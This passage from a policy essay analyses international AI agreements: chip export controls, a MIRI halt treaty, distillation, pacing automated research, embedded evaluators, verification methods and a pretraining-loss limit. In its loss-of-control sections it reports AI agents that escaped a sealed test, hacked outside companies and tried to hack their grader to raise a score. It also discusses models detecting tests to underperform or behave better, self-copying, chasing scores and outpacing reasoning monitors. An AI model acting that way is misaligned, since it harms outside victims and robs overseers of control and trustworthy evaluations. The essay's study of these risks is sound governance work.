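Belfield proposes to build export controls into an agreement that states can join. Members of his Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state that lacked a certified system for regulating frontier AI. An International AI Agency would help set the standards and check compliance. A state that later met the standards could buy chips again. The proposal is modeled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its parties from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to states without the required safeguards.

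The scheme would start with six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) reporting transfers of chips to a registry. Later, a chain of custody would make the last recorded holder responsible for any missing chip, auditors would check chips at random, and new chips would have security features such as location checks. Members would withhold chips from states without certification only after these steps. Belfield expects members to enforce this because none of them would want to supply a "compute haven", a country that uses weak rules to attract AI companies as tax havens use low taxes to attract money.

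He admits that the agreement would reward smuggling, domestic chipmaking and research into training with less compute. Gulf states that import many chips but don't yet regulate frontier AI might also resent it as a club of the privileged, as some states have resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The pressure would probably work on such importers, since they have no chip industry and want a lot of computing power.

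The MIRI team would require more of member states, because its treaty would halt progress at the frontier everywhere and a single reckless project outside it could undo the restraint of all the others. Besides the export ban, the team relies on monitoring members' data centers, which would also keep non-parties from using them over the internet to train forbidden models. The restrictions on research would apply to people and companies from member states wherever they worked. If a non-party came close to superintelligence, the members would respond first with sanctions, then with cyberattacks, and finally by seizing or disabling its hardware.

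The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat such a state. North Korea is an awkward example because it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has managed to live with its small nuclear arsenal, but the precedent is a failure by the team's standard, since the team believes that one superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone.

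The team says that producing state-of-the-art AI hardware would be "virtually impossible" for outsiders if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies. This is plausible, since the coalition would then include every country in the table above and the only serious attempt to copy the whole supply chain. Brazil or Saudi Arabia could not build that chain alone within a decade. Many states can therefore stay outside the agreement, as long as they all depend on its members for chips.

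### If China stays outside

Both proposals look much weaker if the state outside the agreement is China. In 2024, Belfield thought an International AI Agency would more likely be made up of American allies without China, and that a Chinese supply chain independent of foreign suppliers was years if not decades away. China still can't match Nvidia, but it would need only a few thousand H100-equivalents to exceed a cap as low as MIRI's. Huawei produces far more than that, and no export rule can change its output.

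An agreement without China might do better with the less ambitious aim of keeping China behind an advancing frontier. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a 25-fold advantage in computing power is a lead of about two years. The real lead is probably shorter, since Beijing could assign most of its chips to one developer while Nvidia's customers compete with one another. IFP wants stricter controls on equipment and chips for a similar reason, to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI R&D. But the parties would have to keep advancing to hold this lead, because China would catch up if they paused for those two years.

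China could also supply other holdouts. A Gulf state that fails certification under the Secure Chips Agreement could buy Huawei's slower chips without the members' permission. Huawei can't yet spare many chips, so this may take some years.

Force is not a realistic remedy either. Seizing hardware even from a poor country is dangerous, and disabling data centers in a nuclear-armed one could start the war that an agreement ought to prevent. China can also retaliate without violence, because the rest of the chip industry depends on its minerals. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing promised "necessary measures" after the November rule, as the deadline for a minerals deal approached. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) gives January 10, 2027 as the end of the two countries' trade truce, and the Shenzhen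 meeting left the dispute over chips unresolved.

An agreement that holds its members to a low cap therefore needs China as a member, but one that only denies chips to countries without a chip industry does not.

### What a non-party can get without many chips

Chip controls restrict training, but a non-party can avoid most of the training by getting a model that someone else has made. If the developer has published the weights, an agreement can no longer keep the model from non-parties. If it hasn't, a non-party's intelligence service can try to steal them, so the agreement would have to require RAND's security level 5 rather than level 3, which should stop criminals. American export rules are moving toward less control over weights. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule deleted the Biden administration's export category for model weights, though the government had never enforced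 the earlier rule that contained it.

A state with a copy of a model's weights still needs chips to make full use of it. The MIRI team points out that non-parties without many chips could not run high-end models at a competitive cost. With a few servers, a state could use a model to plan an attack on a power grid, but not to serve a whole economy or run thousands of automated researchers. Chip controls therefore limit how much a state can do with a stolen model, even though they can't stop the theft.

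A developer can distill a rival's model by training on a large number of its answers, without stealing its weights. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The report should be read with some caution, because Anthropic was accusing its competitors and supports export controls. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the companies' models improved.

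The numbers do show why chip controls miss distillation. If each answer was a thousand tokens long, the companies collected 16 billion tokens. Training the invented trillion-weight model on them would take

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> ≈ 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP,

or about a three-thousandth of the computation in its pretraining. The 760 H100s that the American rule lets a data center rent to Chinese firms could finish the job in four days. The run would even fall just within the MIRI draft's limit on further training of older models.

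Distillation also has limits. The developer needs a decent model to start from, though it can download one, and its model will usually remain somewhat weaker than the one it copies. A country that relies on distillation therefore lags behind the frontier, but if the parties to the agreement stop developing stronger models, it has time to close most of the gap.

To stop distillation, a rule has to bind the developers inside the agreement, because their models answer the distillers' questions. These developers could verify their customers' identities, warn one another about suspicious accounts and limit how much any customer can collect. IFP wants American agencies and Congress to help companies do this. Detection is difficult because 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average only about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. *If Anyone Builds It*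 mentions a harsher option, a ban on any use of the parties' models by non-parties. The ban would cut off hospitals and schools as well as distillers, and a determined state would still find a reseller in a member country.

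## What must be regulated to prevent loss of control?

Rules to prevent loss of control have to apply earlier in a model's life than most rules against misuse. Criminals and non-parties can do harm with a model only after they get access to it. But a model could cause loss of control from the servers where its developer trained it, before anyone outside the company has used it and while its weights are still secure.

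### Where control can fail

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked the agents to attack either company. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents acted as a swarm whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, and that they tried to hack the program that graded them. He adds that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic.

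The damage was small, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. Amodei worries about a swarm with the same aims and more ability. In September he thought such a swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast goes further than the incidents, which show that frontier models will sometimes break into other people's systems to raise a score, and that a developer can be wrong about whether its test environment is sealed. The incidents don't show that people were unable to stop the agents.

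Testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Apollo, which tests models for misaligned behavior, expects some of the worst dangers to arise in internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company. There, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. A finished model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

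A rule triggered by public release might never apply to the most capable models. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The pause helps prevent misuse, but a company that stops selling its best model can still use it for research.

### Stopping before a dangerous model exists

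MIRI would have governments act before training. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, an agreement has to control inference as well as training. They argue the same for a model that can do much of AI research by itself, because it could find algorithms that make up for missing chips. They consider controls on inference more invasive and wrote their draft to avoid needing them.

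The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored, which would need five years to train a model at the cap, show how much harder those controls would be. Running the invented trillion-weight model on them at 40% utilization gives

6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 3,200 tokens per second.

A cluster that generates 3,200 tokens a second can run 64 copies of an automated researcher or hacker day and night, if each copy writes 50 tokens a second. Such a cluster can therefore run a dangerous model quite well, even though it is nearly useless for building one. To control such a model, the parties would have to monitor clusters much smaller than those needed to build it, or make sure that every copy of the weights stayed in a few guarded places. They would also have to limit the model's access to the internet and read records of what it did, which would expose its users' work. If the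 developer had already published the weights, the parties could control only the chips.

It may be late for the simpler version. MIRI wrote in 2025 that its plan would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon. But the plan leaves existing models in use, which now include those behind the 2026 incidents. A cap on new training runs would still allow OpenAI to test them again in a badly sealed environment, because a test isn't a training run. The cap would prevent the more capable successor that Amodei fears, if algorithms don't improve too fast. Other states could also check compliance with it better than with any other rule in this section, since they would mostly be counting chips and chip-hours.

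The drafters suggest lifting the halt only after alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, has a years-long record of success. They think five years might not be enough. Some developers hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be misaligned themselves or unable to solve the problem, while systems that could solve it may be too dangerous to build. This is a strong argument against relying on the plan, but a weaker one against trying it with existing models during a halt.

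### Regulating automated research

Automated AI R&D worries people at the companies because it may speed up progress until safety work can't keep up, and because it removes the humans who might notice that something is wrong. On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier developers published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) also names Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

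The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces their argument that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, saying that the world may need to pace AI at some future point.

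IFP divides the letter's case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that this would be seriously risky, and that the option to pace is a good response. IFP found evidence for the first claim. In one open-ended safety research project, for example, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time. The other two claims rest more on qualitative arguments, which IFP considers plausible. In August, it was unclear whether partial automation had sped up AI progress overall. Anthropic's measurements showed a faster trend since its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no change.

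METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. Its staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main estimate at 1.9 times the old pace and the 95% confidence interval at 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, that means the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one:

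1.9 − 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. The finding is the best evidence so far that automated research is speeding up a leading developer, and it considerably strengthens IFP's first claim. It is weaker evidence about research without clear right answers. Outsiders also have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative.

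IFP proposes conditional pacing. Officials would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications, or research that makes further automation safer. AI could still improve much faster than it does today, but IFP wants to prevent jumps in hacking ability like Claude Mythos's from happening every day or every week.

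The scheme is appealing because it restricts little if the danger never appears. But a threshold needs a measurement, and METR's shows how hard it is to get a precise one. If a treaty set the limit at twice the earlier pace, a range of 1.1 to 2.9 would let a developer argue that it was well below the limit and a rival argue that the developer was far above it. IFP leaves open whether thresholds should apply to the speed of research or to particular abilities. Limits on abilities might be easier to apply, since a tester can at least repeat a test of whether a model can break into a network.

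A rule on automated research would regulate the process most likely to turn a small failure into an unmanageable one. It would not cover a dangerous model that humans built by ordinary means, and it would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened in a test. Another state would also find compliance very hard to check, because it might learn that a data center was running inference but not whether the work came from a hospital or from the developer's research team.

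### A waiting period for new models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier that includes a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The suggested wait is 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Safety and security work can use the new model immediately.

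The wait would hardly slow research at its present pace. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 180 days, and each one makes its research 20% faster than the last. The company can keep using the older model during the wait, so it loses only the 20% speedup for that time. A 14-day wait would reduce the cycle's progress by about 1%, and a 90-day wait by about 8%.

The wait matters more if the development cycle gets short. When each model helps build the next, every step must take at least as long as the wait, however fast the models work.

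| Waiting period | Most steps in a year | Total waiting over six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 6 | 360 days |
| 90 days | 4 | 540 days |

Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculates the 84 days by assuming that six more generations, each with a 14-day wait, would bring a model that nobody can stop. He finds the delay hopelessly inadequate. His figure is generous to Anthropic because it assumes no progress during each wait. Amodei has written that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. At 14 days each, the waits would add up to a year only after about 26 generations, whereas the version Amodei proposes for law would take about four to six. Fourteen days is also less than the three weeks that CAISI took to assess GLM-5.2, so an outside test of similar length would finish after the new model had started on its successor.

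The wording leaves two gaps. A developer could improve a model in many small steps, with no version "significantly" more capable than the one before. It could also describe capability research as safety research. The two often overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. An agreement would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a full wait, and someone would have to review the exempt teams' work.

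A rival state could not tell from outside which of two models had written a piece of research code. It could more easily verify a rule about where the new model's weights may be kept. For 60 or 90 days, the developer could keep them on a small, separate cluster with room for safety tests but not for thousands of automated researchers. Inspectors could count the cluster's chips and check its connections without learning how the model worked. Anthropic already uses restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the November essay.

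Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay therefore seems to have been useful, and other developers may also have many issues left to fix.

### Duties on the developer

The remaining choice is to regulate the company that trains, tests and uses the model. According to Parekh, Amodei's proposed law would also require a developer to assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the company, and the developer could not proceed with a model that became more capable without matching gains in safety and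 security.

Only duties of this kind would have applied to the July break-in. If the developer had been required to run hacking tests on isolated machines and let someone else check the isolation first, it would at least have had a second opinion on whether the test environment was secure. Such duties would not cover developers that nobody knows about, including a secret state project, or dangers that neither the company nor its evaluators know how to test for.

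Risk assessments that companies write about themselves are a weak foundation. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report left open that the pace might have more than doubled, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

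Outsiders know about these differences because Anthropic let evaluators work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's expectations of embedded evaluators, including that they have expertise in how tests can go wrong and hold no equity in the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

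Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them. Without that requirement, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also doubts that evaluators on modest pay will stay independent of a company where they might soon apply for a job. METR's November findings are some evidence against him, since they contradicted Anthropic's public statements. But Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see, and it can end the arrangement. A treaty could create the requirement that Karpf finds missing by obliging each party to mandate evaluators by law and to pay them itself.

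The harder problem is how much another government would learn. An evaluator with an employee's access sees the training methods that competitors most want, so neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors do the evaluation. Each would probably receive only the conclusions of evaluators the other side had chosen. Beijing would have little reason to trust a report from METR, a California nonprofit, if the important evidence were blacked out, and Washington would trust a Chinese equivalent even less.

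Incident reports are easier to check when the incident has a victim. Hugging Face itself noticed the break-in, and a government whose networks are broken into can ask why nobody reported it. The safety channel that the United States and China set up in September could carry such reports. When an incident stays inside a company, nobody outside witnesses it, so the information would have to come from whistleblowers and evaluators.

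### Halt, pace or neither

People who want a halt think none of this is enough. In 2025, more than 50,000 people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments act against much smaller risks in the nuclear industry. The argument holds if the estimate is roughly right and a halt would substantially lower the risk. Their own warnings about secret projects and better algorithms cast doubt on the second condition.

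Häggström goes further and says a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Amodei considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable. He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, values the technology's benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic would delay the frontier by only a few months if it stopped alone, about as long as the 84 days that Häggström mocks. Stopping alone would achieve more only if it persuaded others to follow, which its supporters are counting on.

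Pacing has the widest support among people who build and regulate AI. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have backed some form of it. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed and should not shield companies from lawsuits, but he considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice woefully inadequate.

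Others doubt that the risk justifies either course. Parekh notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with Amodei's first essay and that Washington called the alarm a hoax. According to a summary by the Improve the News Foundation, skeptics argue that the case for doom depends on a chain of premises, that real systems have already disproved those premises, and that defenders need experience with advanced models. The last point is sound, and it counts against a long halt more than against a waiting period that exempts safety work. The claim that real systems have disproved the premises is hard to maintain after July, when agents left a sealed test and attacked strangers without being told to. A skeptic can still fairly say that a few contained break-ins are far from a catastrophe.

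IFP thinks agreed thresholds could help these groups compromise, because much of their disagreement is about how far automation will go. A government that expects research to speed up only slightly gives up little by promising to act if the speed-up becomes extreme. It would still have to accept someone else's measurement of the speed-up, and METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of the measurement it published.

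## Are the objects that can be checked the ones that matter for risk?

Hardware is easy to check but gives only a rough idea of danger. Inspectors could count the chips in a large data center in a few days without reading any code, but the count would not have shown the speed-up in research that METR found at Anthropic. A model's abilities and a developer's conduct are better indicators of danger, but other states can hardly check them without learning secrets.

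Ease of checking matters because states are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues. In an interview described in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of AI became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

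### Ranking the five objects

The ranks below are a judgment, with 1 as the best. They assume that the developer keeps the model's weights private.

| Regulated object | Ease of checking | Why | Closeness to the danger | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | Few factories make AI chips, and inspectors can count them without seeing what they compute | 4 | The same chip can train a hacking model or recommend videos |
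| Data center | 2 | Satellites can find large sites, but not small ones or what is inside | 5 | The building may contain no AI chips at all |
| Training run | 3 | Inspectors need evidence of what every large group of chips was doing | 3 | A run's size is a rough guide to ability, and better methods make it rougher |
| Model | 4 | Testers need the real weights and a sound test | 1 | A test can look for the dangerous ability itself |
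| Developer | 5 | The evidence is in internal records and in what employees know | 2 | Careless handling can release a dangerous model, but does little harm with a weak one |

Chips rank above data centers in both columns, which fits Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips. Models rank above developers in both, but testing the model alone would not have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's test environment before the July break-in. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the model moves to the top of the first column, because any state can download it.

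The training run may be further from the danger than its middle rank suggests. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's figures. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. California and New York use 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, so their laws could miss some of the strongest ones. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June. MIRI's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> would probably still stop such models, but also many harmless ones.

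### Three things to prove

Scher and Thiergart examine three goals inspectors might have: locating chips, showing that no large training run is under way, and proving that the model under test is the real one.

Physical inspection can achieve much of the first goal immediately if states let inspectors in. Remote location checks disclose less, since they can show only a chip's approximate location. Both methods work for chips that inspectors already know about. To show that it has no others, a state can only let inspectors into more sites until its rival stops asking for access.

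For the second goal, inspectors would check a data center's compute accounts by re-running a sample of the declared work. How big the sample must be depends on the cap. Suppose the records divide the year into pieces of one chip working for one hour, and a cheat has put false entries in a share *f* of them. If inspectors re-run *n* random pieces and a false entry always fails, they catch the cheat with probability

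1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At a site with 100,000 H100s, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP uses about 0.08% of the year's chip-hours, so inspectors would have to check nearly 3,800 pieces of the site's work for a 95% chance of catching it. For a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 37 pieces are enough. Checking the larger sample would take 100 chips only a day and a half.

Re-running a piece of a training run takes little computation, but inspectors can do it only if they have the developer's code, its data and the weights as they stood at that point in the run, which the developer most wants to keep from rivals. The developer could also split a forbidden run into many small jobs and record each one truthfully. Each job would then pass, so inspectors would have to check whether any job started from weights that another had produced.

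Another approach is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip may exchange data with. Its casing would destroy the processor if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. They considered most of the methods in their report unready, but thought more access for human inspectors could often make up for the missing technology.

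For the third goal, the tester must know that the weights being tested are the same as those being trained or deployed. Scher and Thiergart would run the test in a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a chip, but their doubts about its security were justified. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are running protected code. The researchers could also use those keys to fake the proof for Nvidia's AI chips.

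Even with perfect hardware, states could confirm only that the right model took the test. The model might detect the test and deliberately underperform, or it might become dangerous only when someone connects it to other models and tools. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as at an early stage, so states may be unable to verify many important properties of a model even after engineers solve the security problems.

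### What has changed since 2024

The fullest review since then is *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), written at Oxford with researchers from many other institutions. To make the problem hard, they assumed that training spread over many sites works almost as well as training in one place, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. They then judged what states could verify today and after five years of serious effort.

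| Agreement | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Regulate computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

To regulate data centers, the two sides would install special-purpose verification hardware at each site and build a shared data center that both had inspected. The shared center could check one side's records without showing them to the other.

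The "no" for data centers today seems to contradict Scher and Thiergart, who thought states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and would let inspectors into data centers when the technology isn't ready. Harack and colleagues want a system that states would accept even for their most sensitive work. A government could therefore start now if it were frightened enough to admit foreign inspectors. Otherwise it would have to wait for the hardware.

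*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from China and Western countries, compares approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and treats the three as complementary. Most of the methods above fit one of these headings. Inspectors and staff interviews provide oversight, re-running declared work provides proof, and secure processors or slow cables build the limit into the infrastructure. Oversight needs the least new technology but reveals the most information to foreigners. Proof reveals less, provided both sides trust the machine that does the checking. Infrastructure can make some violations impractical, but somebody has to install it and make sure nobody removes it.

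Shih and colleagues also examine how governments can turn a goal into a concrete claim that others can check. "We will keep AI under human control" is too vague for an inspector to check, but two engineers could trace the cables at a site to check that "no group of more than 128 chips at this site has a fast connection to the outside." Negotiators who need checkable claims will tend to choose ones about hardware, even when they are worried about how AI behaves.

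### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki suggested a measure between the size of a training run and the abilities of a finished model. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone, and then they would set the next one. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up.

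Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, a limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on FLOP, because loss also reflects improvements in algorithms. A developer that found a way to train with a tenth of the computation could build a much stronger model within a FLOP limit, but a loss limit would not let it build one that predicts text any better than before. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which gives an earlier warning than tests of the finished model.

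The proposal gives no exact limit, but it mentions a range to worry about. In the forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.70 means that the model is on average about as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the rate that METR measured for 2026, OpenAI would enter the range about two and a half months after the November model and leave it six weeks later. Governments would then have very little time to negotiate a limit at the top of the range. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, OpenAI would take almost a year and a half to reach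 the range.

Davidmanheim also points out that developers measure loss in different units. Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one developer's software splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other's into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, and the second model looks much closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead solves this. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was easy and that they had not made a specific proposal. Developers would also need a common test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI tested on its own private code, so nobody can compare its 0.732 with the 0.225 that Anthropic reports for its best internal model.

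A tester checking a loss limit would need the model's weights from the end of pretraining and proof that the developer built its later models from them. This is about as intrusive as testing a finished model. The result is also commercially sensitive. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic in December, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the figures he uses. The score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

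| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The three Claude models gained more than 10 points with no measurable change in loss.

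Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how training slows down in its last stage, or train the model partly on some goal other than predicting the next token. The model would then score badly on the official measure and still do well after reinforcement learning. Customers wouldn't mind, because they don't pay for a low loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

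Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to understate, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. That is true of models on sale, but when a developer uses a model only for its own research, there are no customers to notice that it performs better in use than on tests. These internal models are also the ones most likely to speed up AI research.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, and a mistake in how a task awards points can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence he cites an automated audit for misaligned behavior in four models given the same post-training. The scores, where lower is better, fell as model size increased: 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67.

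This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly admits. It covers only four models, and the largest was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which could by itself explain its good behavior. There is also some contrary evidence. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives a monitor that reads the reasoning less information. Kaplan replies that developers can build better monitors from the same stronger models. That may be true, but the monitors would have to improve at least as fast as the models they watch.

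He would keep loss as an early warning and also track the abilities of finished models, how well they evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results. Most of these measurements belong near the bottom of the table's first column.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, rejects any limit on how capable a model may be, whether measured by loss or ability, because developers would keep discovering better methods while they waited below the limit. If a rival stole those methods, the pause would probably end suddenly. He prefers caps on compute, which also leave fewer chips for experiments. His objection is strong against an agreement that regulates only models, but an agreement that also restricted research would partly answer it.

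### How much would a loss limit slow progress?

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. For each one he measured the loss of the underlying base model on recent text, adjusted for differences in tokens, and looked up its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He then fitted an equation of the form

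score = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × years,

where *c* is the yearly improvement among models with equal loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued without any fall in loss. The 95% interval for that share runs from 35% to 75%.

A gain of 20 points would then take 2.9 years under a loss limit instead of 1.5. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and adds that halving it might even be the right amount. Epoch AI's figures also suggest that training after pretraining matters a great deal. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models without that training.

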